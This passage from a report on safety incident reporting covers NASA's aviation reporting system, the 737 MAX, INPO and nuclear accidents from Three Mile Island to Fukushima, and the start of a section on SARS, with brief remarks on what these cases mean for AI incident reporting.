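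United also misjudged its own near miss. Its investigators showed the chart to several pilots, who all read it correctly, and the airline concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. This was a natural mistake because United had only one case to examine. Half an hour before Flight 514 crashed, another crew received a similar clearance for the same runway, asked the controller how low they could safely go, and landed without trouble. Anyone who had seen all these cases together would have suspected the clearance rather than the pilots.

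### A go-between that cannot punish

The FAA's own reporting programme, set up in 1975, failed. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that pilots' and controllers' organisations distrusted the agency because they believed it had manipulated the data from an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA had also started a scheme for reporting near collisions in 1968, but it withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year and abandoned the scheme when the reports dwindled.

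The FAA agreed to pay for a new system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and let NASA run it. NASA knew a great deal about human error in flying and had no power to punish pilots. The system opened in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

Reporting is voluntary. Anyone who sees a danger, such as a pilot, controller or mechanic, can describe it on a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the form and can phone the reporter if something is unclear. They then return the strip as proof of filing, without keeping a copy, and delete anything in the text that could identify the people involved. The FAA's own rules forbid it to use the report against anyone, but NASA must pass on reports of crimes and accidents with the names still attached.

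The FAA may still learn about a mistake in some other way, for example from a controller who watched it happen. Here the system offers a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who report in good faith, within set limits. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can record that a pilot broke a rule but will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

- the pilot broke the rule by accident;
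- the event involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the event, or of when the pilot should have noticed it.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the former UN official and pilot Gabriel Accascina describes using this promise. A controller told Accascina to "remain clear" of a busy zone of airspace, but another radio call blocked part of the message and Accascina heard "you are cleared". No accident resulted, and Accascina reported the mistake because NASA had no interest in blaming anyone. The safe harbour excludes accidents, so it rarely prevents a victim from getting justice and is much easier to defend than a general amnesty.

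NASA publishes the anonymous reports in a searchable database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter for pilots. It also reports urgent problems to whoever can fix them. In one early case, a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night accepted an instruction to descend to 3,500 feet, then grew worried about the mountains. The pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report, and NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure at Las Vegas. The danger was almost the same as at Dulles, but this time the FAA dealt with it before anyone died.

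NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, and most reports don't lead to one. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

Anonymity also makes some reports less useful. To win the support of the aviation organisations, the FAA agreed at the start to remove the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from the database. This protected reporters and their employers, but it also withheld the aircraft model, which is the first thing a mechanic tracing a faulty part would have wanted to know.

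### The 1979 dispute over immunity

The original safe harbour was much wider. One report protected everyone involved in an incident, even if the FAA had its own evidence against them. In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced a plan to end this "blanket immunity". Reports would stay confidential, but filing one would no longer protect a pilot if someone else had seen them break a rule.

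Bond had some good arguments. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and immunity had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also said the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports.

The pilots' and controllers' unions replied that nobody would describe an incident in detail if the FAA could then build a case on it. Technically they had misread the plan, because the FAA would never have seen the reports. But as Eisenbraun notes, pilots who distrusted the agency might not appreciate the difference, and a system that depends on volunteers can fail because of a misunderstanding. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the committee that oversaw the FAA, also found that about 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed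 because the FAA missed the 45-day deadline for asking NASA about them.

The two sides compromised on rules close to today's. Only a person who files a report and has a clean record gets protection. The FAA can still finish its investigation and record a violation, so a pilot can't use this protection repeatedly.

Pilots evidently found the narrower promise good enough. The system received a little over 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s and 2,568 in March 1996 alone. But reports from controllers fell from roughly 180 a month in the early years, about 44 percent of the total, to 83 in March 1996. Their union had warned Congress that controllers would stop reporting if their reports could get colleagues into trouble. It is hard to know whether the compromise caused this drop, because the government also dismissed more than 11,000 controllers in 1981 for going on strike.

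### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose fifty airlines face the same hidden hazard. Each encounters it about once in ten years, and one encounter in twenty ends in an accident. After one encounter, an airline understands the hazard and removes it.

If the airlines share nothing, each has to learn about the hazard from its own first encounter. With fifty encounters, each carrying a one-in-twenty chance of an accident, the expected number of accidents is 2.5. If the first airline to meet the hazard tells the others, and they remove it at once, there is only one encounter and the expected number is 0.05. Sharing makes the industry fifty times safer from this hazard, without any airline flying more carefully.

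In practice a fix takes time. Fifty airlines together have about five encounters a year, so if the fix takes a year, there will be about six encounters, counting the first, and an expected 0.3 accidents.

People also don't report everything. Suppose they report half of their near misses, while an accident always comes to light. The chance that any one encounter reveals the hazard is then

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.5) = 0.525

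so the industry needs an average of 1/0.525, or about 1.9, encounters to discover it. That gives about 0.1 accidents.

| What the airlines do | Expected accidents from this hazard |
|---|---|
| Each learns only from its own first encounter | 2.5 |
| All learn from the first encounter, but the fix takes a year | 0.3 |
| They report half of near misses and fix the hazard at once | 0.1 |
| All learn from the first encounter and fix the hazard at once | 0.05 |

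On these numbers, slow repairs matter more than missing reports. Underreporting would do as much damage as a one-year delay in repairs only if the share of near misses reported fell to about one in eight. The FAA had more than four years between TWA's letter and the crash.

One report often isn't enough to explain a hazard, as United's experience showed, although the calculation assumes it is. Pooling reports helps with this too. If each of fifty airlines meets a hazard once in ten years, each will probably put it down to bad luck, but someone who reads all their reports will see it about five times a year. The gain disappears if the airlines' equipment and procedures differ so much that one airline's lesson is useless to the rest.

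### Does it work in practice?

The system had processed more than 338,000 reports by 1996, and NASA had received over 2.3 million by April 2026. According to the FAA's 2021 guidance, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The report counts are good evidence that pilots trust the system, but they don't measure how many crashes the reports prevented, which NASA considers unknowable.

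Denmark provides better evidence on why people report incidents. In 1997 its freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, shows that the number of reports fell by half between 1996 and 1998.

Denmark's parliament changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that pilots and controllers who report an incident within 72 hours are now safe from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage or gross negligence such as drunkenness. Anyone who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offence. GAIN Working Group E, a panel of aviation safety specialists, cites an official at Denmark's air traffic control provider, who said that controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year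 to more than 900 in the first year. Flight crews' reports rose by over 75 percent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

Supporters of non-punitive reporting often cite the rise from 15 to 900 reports. However, the same law made reporting compulsory and let the state fine people who failed to report, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the promise of immunity. The earlier fall is more convincing evidence because the main change in 1997 was that outsiders could read the reports, and the number submitted then fell by half.

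More reports don't necessarily lead to fewer accidents, and the Danish evidence that they do is weak. The authority noticed many reports of runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be, and started a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Among private pilots, recorded incursions rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The campaign may well have worked, but the initial rise was probably because it made pilots more likely to report incursions, and some of the later fall could be because they lost interest in reporting.

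In the best test of whether airlines learn from near misses, they learned from some kinds but not others. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that came without a clear warning of serious danger. A reporting system could add most in these cases, because people notice obvious dangers without help.

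Success in aviation also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. US nuclear operators created an institute to share lessons after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but the railways have struggled to do the same. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a railway version of the aviation system. NASA runs both but can't make railway companies take part, and only 23 of about 800 in the US had joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers could be just as hard to recruit, since they compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details.

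### What near-miss reports can't tell you

Voluntary reports don't measure how often something goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 pilots a year misread a certain chart and 10 percent of them report it, producing 100 reports. If a new chart halves the mistakes while a publicity campaign triples the share that pilots report, reports will rise to 150 and safety will seem to have worsened. GAIN Working Group E therefore advises treating a rise in reports as a healthy sign. This is sensible, but reports sometimes rise because things are getting worse.

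Researchers can occasionally estimate how many incidents go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's databases. But these collisions are easier to detect than a misunderstanding over the radio, because a bird usually leaves a mark on the plane, whereas someone has to check the recording to find evidence of a misunderstanding.

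A more worrying limit is that people may mistake a near miss for a success, as with the sticking valve. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes work by Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that this happens when people see the event as a disaster that did not occur. This would explain the airline results, since an obvious danger is hard to mistake for a success. Circulating only the bare facts of a near miss could therefore do harm. A bulletin that reads "crew descended early, landed normally" might lead other pilots to think that descending early is fine, so it should include how close the plane came to the mountain.

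The long fall in airline accidents does not show how much reporting helped. According to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, the crash of Flight 514 also led to clearer communication between pilots and controllers and to ground proximity warning systems, which sound an alarm when a plane is dangerously close to the terrain. The altitude alarm on Flight 514 had sounded only seven seconds before impact. An earlier alarm can prevent a crash even if no pilot has filed a report, and airlines adopted the new equipment while the reporting system was growing.

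### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots can only report what they can see. Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, handled differently from earlier 737s because its engines were larger and mounted further forward. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

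Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. They had learned MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA believed, but did not tell the officials deciding what training pilots needed.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that tilts the plane's nose down, on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that was tilting the plane, and they landed safely. The captain then reported the problem, as a good reporting culture requires, but he wrote only about faulty speed and altitude readings and a warning light, and didn't mention the motor. Mechanics treated the symptoms he listed, and the next morning a different crew took off in the same plane and crashed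 into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Indonesian investigators later criticised the captain's incomplete report. A fuller report might well have kept that plane on the ground, but it could not have explained the danger to other airlines, because the captain had never heard of MCAS. The Lion Air crew had nothing like the chart that let the United crew at Dulles work out what had happened when they looked at it again.

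After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS. Within weeks, some American pilots were using NASA's system to complain about the plane and its manual. By then the hazard was known, and the problem was how slowly it was being fixed. The FAA reminded pilots how to switch off the motor and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The next crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people.

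Before the Lion Air flights, the people who knew enough to describe the danger worked at Boeing. Any of them could have reported it to NASA, which accepts reports from anyone, but the safe harbour gave them little reason to. It protects a pilot's licence from the FAA, but it doesn't stop a company from firing an engineer who reports its design.

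## What does nuclear power show about hidden and shared warnings?

In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor builder Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in a memo that operators could wreck one of the company's reactors by turning down its emergency cooling too soon. The company didn't pass the warning on to the power companies that ran its reactors. Thirteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made this mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

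### Where the warning stopped

The cooling system at Three Mile Island had a relief valve that opened when the pressure rose too high and should have closed when it fell. On 28 March 1979 the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, found that a light in the control room misled the operators because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the water level rising in the tank beneath the valve, thought the system was overfilling, and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

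Much the same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio. The valve stuck, and the operators, misled by the water level, cut back the pumps. Davis-Besse escaped damage because its reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Dunn wrote in his memo that it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that at full power the water would have fallen below the top of the core.

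Before the Three Mile Island accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, an average of once for each of the company's nine operating reactors. Only Babcock & Wilcox could see the pattern, and it didn't tell its customers. One of the failures happened at Three Mile Island a year before the accident, and the plant's owner responded by installing the indicator light that later misled the operators.

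Nobody at Babcock & Wilcox seems to have tried to hide the danger. Dunn proposed new instructions on when operators could safely turn the pumps down. The department responsible for writing to customers worried that the instructions might cause other problems, asked another department about them in August 1978, and still hadn't sent them when the accident happened. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, had independently identified the same danger. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply to him and never told its other customers.

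The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, also had the information. One of its officials pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake, and the agency later received Michelson's analysis. It investigated the Davis-Besse incident but sent no warning to the power companies. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year trying to interest colleagues in the incident, and finally raised it with two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident.

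Sharing the warning would probably have prevented the accident, because the remedy required no new equipment, only an instruction to leave the pumps running. But its effect would have depended on how it was sent. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background sorted the reports from other plants. Their summaries could take months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on the subject. A routine bulletin might have gone unread until after the accident, but the plant would have been less likely to overlook an order from the NRC to rewrite its emergency procedure.

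### An institute that inspects its own members

After the accident, American power companies cancelled nearly 100 planned or partly built reactors. The owners of the remaining reactors realised that another accident at the worst-run plant could shut down all the others, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979, and every US nuclear operator has belonged to it since.

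INPO studies failures and mistakes at every plant and tells all operators about those that could happen elsewhere, a job nobody had done properly at Babcock & Wilcox. It also sends a team to inspect each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors are on loan from other power companies, so they know the work and can take good ideas back to their own companies. James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, described the system in 2010 testimony, reprinted in Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011). By then, more than 13,000 experts on loan had served on INPO's teams.

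INPO has no legal power over its members, and in the early years some of them ignored its findings. It therefore began giving each plant a numerical rating, which it discusses with all the chief executives at an annual meeting. This method became known as "management by embarrassment" through Rees's account of it. A bad rating also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer uses the ratings to set premiums. The insurer covers only companies that belong to INPO.

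If a plant's managers still don't respond, INPO can take its complaints to their superiors. The best-known case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO's complaints to the company's board helped to remove its top executives. But INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. The executives left only after the NRC shut the plant down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty, so the success of INPO's private pressure depended on a public regulator.

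American power companies were also unusually well placed to share their mistakes. In the 1980s most of them held local monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by telling another company how a pump had failed. This matters for anyone who hopes to copy the system, including the scholars discussed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) who see nuclear incident reporting as a model for AI.

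### The argument over secrecy

INPO doesn't publish its ratings or inspection reports. At first it sent each report to the whole industry, but it later limited access to the plant's owner, the insurer and the NRC. Ellis said that the restriction made discussions of problems more open. Rees also argues that confidentiality made candour possible, because engineers could tell a visiting team what worried them without it appearing in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

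GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) summarises the more detailed reasons INPO gave Congress's auditors for not publishing its plant reports. INPO's inspectors list where each plant falls short of a standard of excellence, so if the reports were public, raising the standard would make plants look worse. INPO also argued that a company that had to answer to the public would become defensive and might aim only to meet the legal minimum. INPO has an obvious interest in believing this, but Danish pilots and controllers behaved in much the same way, filing half as many reports when outsiders could read them.

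Secrecy can still be the worse policy if it lets a company ignore what its staff reveal. Suppose that staff tell a confidential inspector about 80 percent of a plant's problems and the owner fixes 70 percent of those, or 56 percent of the total. If the findings are public, staff might reveal only 50 percent, but an embarrassed owner might fix 95 percent of those, or about 48 percent of the total. Secrecy works better in this case. But a bad owner might fix only 40 percent of what inspectors find in private, or 32 percent of the total, and then publicity would work better. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the right policy depends on the owner.

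In 1985 a group of executives advising the industry, led by Lee Sillin, a former chairman of Northeast Utilities, recommended that INPO publicly name both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. According to Stoneturn Consultants, this was the group's only recommendation that the industry rejected. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, also called for chronic poor performers to be named publicly.

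Critics are partly right that even the regulator can't check INPO's work. GAO found that the NRC's inspectors had to read INPO's report on their plant, but could not take a copy or use it as the basis for regulatory action. If a report raised an urgent safety question, inspectors could ask the company what it was doing about it. NRC staff couldn't name a case in which this had happened, and said their inspectors usually knew about the serious problems already.

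INPO's private work also replaced some of the NRC's public work. In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to inspect the management of ten plants. It then cut these inspections to three to six a year because INPO was doing similar ones. Over about two years around 1990, the NRC dropped roughly a dozen public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry. One would have described faulty settings on relief valves at three plants. The warnings still reached operators but not the public, and GAO recommended that the NRC issue its own notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

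A group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader fought for years to make the NRC release INPO's warnings, but lost in 1993 when the Supreme Court let a ruling against it stand. Rees's account of why INPO needs secrecy, the leading one, relies on documents that INPO would have kept secret. Rees was able to get them from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which belonged to INPO but was also a federal agency, so freedom of information law required it to release them.

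INPO keeps its assessments secret, but plants must report serious failures to the NRC, which publishes nearly all of the reports. An outsider can find out that a pump failed, but not that INPO thinks the plant's managers are careless.

### Did the plants become safer?

In the early 1980s a typical US reactor shut down automatically seven times a year, but by the 2000s, according to Ellis, the typical number was zero. Workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. Plants produced 91 percent of the electricity they could have made by running constantly at full power, up from 63 percent.

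The number of automatic shutdowns is a better indicator of disaster risk than the injury rates that misled BP before the Texas City explosion. The accident at Three Mile Island began with an automatic shutdown. Valves, pumps and operators all have to respond correctly each time a reactor shuts down. If the chance of a serious mistake stays the same each time, cutting shutdowns to a seventh also cuts accidents of this kind to a seventh.

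It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. After Three Mile Island the NRC also ordered companies to write new emergency procedures, and in 1983 it introduced stricter rules on reporting events. The NRC's 2019 *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* gives the reporting rules significant credit for focusing attention on the lessons of experience. INPO and the NRC can therefore both cite the same falling numbers as evidence that their work helped. Every operator joined INPO at the start, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

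Economists have only partly overcome this problem. In *Learning by Accident?* (1996), Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell found that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island, but comparing the years before and after can't separate INPO's influence from the NRC's. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) used a better comparison, but to answer a different question. From the late 1990s, some power companies sold their reactors to firms that earned money only by selling electricity, while others kept theirs under regulated prices. Hausman found that safety didn't get worse at the reactors that were sold, and by some measures it improved.

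One likely reason is that an unplanned shutdown is expensive, so even a firm that cares only about profit will try to prevent one. Some of the long decline may therefore have little to do with peer pressure or shared warnings. But stopping a reactor that looks healthy to search for hidden damage also costs money, so there the profit motive works against safety.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse had another near miss in 1985, when equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplied water to its steam generators. The NRC had recommended an extra pump in 1979 but gave the owner time to consider alternatives. In March 2002, workers found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

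Cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes in the lid. Boric acid in the water, which helps control the reactor, had eaten through 165 millimetres of carbon steel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that only a stainless steel lining 6.35 millimetres thick was left to hold back the high-pressure water inside. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue in the US nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

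Workers could have found the corrosion years earlier. An NRC team concluded that evidence of it went back to at least 1998, according to Nuclear Engineering International. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that by then the boric acid crystals on the vessel were so thick that staff couldn't see the metal. The owner, FirstEnergy, had not reported these signs to the NRC.

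But better reporting might not have been enough, because the NRC already had some of the evidence. GAO found that NRC inspectors knew about signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully report them. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good operator, so it asked the company fewer questions. In *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC task force blamed the agency, the owner and the wider industry for failing to follow up relevant experience, including two cases of corrosion in 1987.

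In 2001, after other plants found cracked tubes, the NRC wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy preferred to wait for a planned refuelling, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. According to CBS News, consultants hired by GAO later said the agency's reasons for the delay "lacked credibility". FirstEnergy paid $28 million in a 2006 settlement with the Justice Department and admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information to get the extra time.

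INPO's peer inspections didn't prevent this either, although at its usual pace it would have visited the plant at least once while the acid was eating into the lid. After the discovery, INPO blamed Davis-Besse, in a confidential report to operators, for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same. The public found out only because somebody leaked the report to the *New York Times* (Ideastream Public Media, 2002). Protecting a frightened engineer is a good reason for secrecy, but it does little to justify hiding a general warning about the industry from people who live near its reactors.

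### What Soviet designers knew before Chernobyl

Secrecy went much further in the Soviet Union, but the flaw that helped to destroy the fourth reactor at Chernobyl in 1986 was not a complete secret. A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core should slow the chain reaction. At Chernobyl, the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath its graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in some conditions an emergency shutdown could begin by increasing the power at the bottom of the core.

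Engineers discovered the effect in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl. The chief designer informed other plants with this type of reactor and announced a limit on how many rods operators could fully withdraw. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an expert group at the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, nobody imposed the limit or corrected the rods. People apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and they forgot about the problem.

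The authorities had hidden an earlier warning more thoroughly. In 1975 a reactor of the same type at Leningrad had an accident that released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. According to a Soviet commission whose report the IAEA reprints, investigators understood that the reactor's design was to blame, but nobody told the people in charge of running these reactors.

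Chernobyl's operators knew they had to keep a minimum number of control rods in the core, but thought this was only to keep the power evenly spread. On 26 April 1986, they withdrew almost all the rods during a badly planned test. The IAEA's experts were not certain what started the final surge in power, but thought the shutdown rods had probably contributed decisively when they began to drop.

Telling the plants that the flaw existed didn't prevent the Chernobyl accident. A full account of the Leningrad accident and the rods might have prevented it, because operators who knew that a shutdown could raise the power would have had a good reason to abandon the test. But safety would still have depended on their judgement in the middle of the night. Redesigning the rods, or preventing operators from withdrawing them completely, would have been safer. Either change required a regulator strong enough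 to overrule the designers, and the Soviet Union didn't have one. The engineers knew what to do, since the authorities announced the main technical changes less than six weeks after the explosion.

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation in Vienna gave the world's nuclear experts an account of the Chernobyl accident that blamed the operators and left out the defective control rods. A former Soviet nuclear inspector told Nuclear Engineering International that the published causes were falsified. Soviet experts acknowledged the flaw in the rods the following year, after Western analysts had begun to suspect it. The deception helped put the blame on the plant's staff, several of whom went to prison, but it didn't stop engineers from modifying other Soviet reactors.

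The Soviet authorities' silence in the first few days after the Chernobyl accident added to the harm. They began evacuating nearby Pripyat about 36 hours after the explosion. They told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after alarms had gone off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Many children in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia kept drinking milk that contained radioactive iodine. By 2005, doctors in the worst-affected areas had diagnosed more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children or teenagers. The accident probably caused a large share of these cases, though few of the patients had died.

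Poland's response suggests how a prompt warning could have helped. The country's own instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl on 28 April, and the next day it began giving out ordinary iodine, which stops the thyroid from absorbing the radioactive kind. More than 10 million children received it. Iodine works best when taken before exposure or within a few hours, so the people closest to the reactor had the most to gain from an immediate announcement.

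### TEPCO's records and the tsunami

In 2000 a former inspector for General Electric told the Japanese government that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed damage to a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. The regulator gave the inspector's name to TEPCO and took two years to make the case public. TEPCO then admitted that it had falsified inspection records at several plants, including records of cracks. Its president and chairman resigned, and by the spring of 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

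Honest records of cracks would not have kept the sea out of Fukushima Daiichi, although people often cite this scandal to explain the three meltdowns there after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. TEPCO's own calculation in 2008 was more important. It showed that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which the company had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres. Managers asked for more research, and TEPCO did not give the regulator the higher figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

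Japanese judges have disagreed about whether acting on such estimates would have saved the plant. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable, because the tsunami was larger than officials could have expected and would probably have flooded the plant even if a new sea wall had been built. A month later, the Tokyo District Court found that making the buildings watertight could have prevented the disaster, and ordered former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. A higher court overturned that order in 2025 because it did not think the executives could have foreseen the tsunami.

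In 2007 the government of Ibaraki prefecture, south of Fukushima, published a new estimate of the tsunamis that could strike its coast. The owner of the Tokai Daini nuclear plant responded by building a 6.1-metre wall to protect its seawater pumps. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got through an unfinished part of the defences and disabled one pump, but two of the three emergency generators kept working. Tokai Daini faced a much smaller wave than Fukushima Daiichi, so its wall doesn't prove that TEPCO could have done the same. But Tokai Daini's owner did act on a published estimate within three years, about as long as TEPCO kept its own estimate from the regulator.

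TEPCO admitted in 2012 that it had worried about taking new precautions against a severe accident. Local residents might conclude that its reactors weren't safe enough already, and opponents could use the precautions against it in court. Publicity gave owners of the American mines a reason to improve safety, but the fear of it gave TEPCO a reason not to address a danger.

After the meltdowns began, the Japanese government also held back computer forecasts that could have reduced the harm by showing where the fallout was likely to go. By the time it published them on 23 March, some families from the town of Namie had unknowingly fled into the path of the radiation.

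### What countries tell each other

No treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident. Five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident could send a significant amount of radioactivity across a border, the country responsible must now immediately notify the IAEA and any country at risk, and give details including when and where it happened. Countries may report accidents with nuclear weapons but don't have to.

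The convention works only if the country responsible admits the accident. In autumn 2017, instruments across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *PNAS* that it had most likely come from the Mayak nuclear site in Russia. Russia denied this, and no country has reported the release. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the country responsible could argue that it had no duty to report the release. The case also shows that instruments can detect a release without identifying what went wrong, which operators of similar plants need to know.

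In 1989, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which does internationally much of what INPO does in the United States. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. Teams from other countries inspect each plant and keep the results confidential. TEPCO had been a member for more than twenty years when the tsunami hit Fukushima. WANO has since made its inspections more frequent, but there is still no worldwide insurer or regulator to put pressure on a member that ignores it.

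Governments review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996. About every three years, each member writes a report on the safety of its nuclear plants, answers written questions from the others, and discusses the report at a meeting in Vienna. The convention provides for no penalties or inspections. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed countries to upgrade old reactors, but the members settled in 2015 for a declaration that created no new legal requirements.

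The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) details how well the convention's 98 members comply. Before the meeting in April 2026, 13 of them sent no report and another 11 sent theirs late. Eleven members didn't attend, and 33 asked no written questions. These lapses are less serious because none of the 13 that failed to report has a nuclear power plant. Members also answered about 96 percent of the 5,481 questions on time. But China, which has one of the world's largest fleets of reactors, reported late, and Bangladesh, which is building its first nuclear plant, didn't answer the questions it received. Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, isn't a member.

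The reviews can be well attended without being demanding. Countries write their own reports and discuss them in groups, which reach their findings by consensus. The Convention on Nuclear Safety acknowledged that groups were still judging countries differently. Afterwards, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, announced in *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all participants had agreed the country was properly fulfilling its obligations. Lithuania may well deserve this praise, but a member with worse reactors could receive similar praise.

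The public sees less than other governments do. At the time of the meeting, only 12 of the 85 national reports were available on the IAEA's website. The IAEA publishes each of the others 90 days after the meeting unless the country that submitted it objects.

Even when a member is completely honest about a problem, the others may be unable to do anything about it. Ukraine told the meeting that it could meet only part of its duties because it had lost control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces seized in 2022. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said the Russian presence prevented Ukraine from regulating the plant. Other members disputed how the plant should appear in the reports, and the official summary mentions their disagreement in a footnote.

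## What does biosecurity show about reporting outbreaks and laboratory accidents?

In November 2002 a new lung disease, later named SARS, began to spread in Guangdong, in southern China. The Chinese government reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003, a day after an email about deaths in the province had reached WHO's Beijing office. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, a study of outbreak reporting, gives the official figures as 300 cases and five deaths. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangzhou stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. It reached 29 countries and killed 774 people.

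The concealment continued after the first report. In early April China's health minister said Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, then told journalists that a single military hospital in the city had 60. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and raised the city's official count roughly tenfold.

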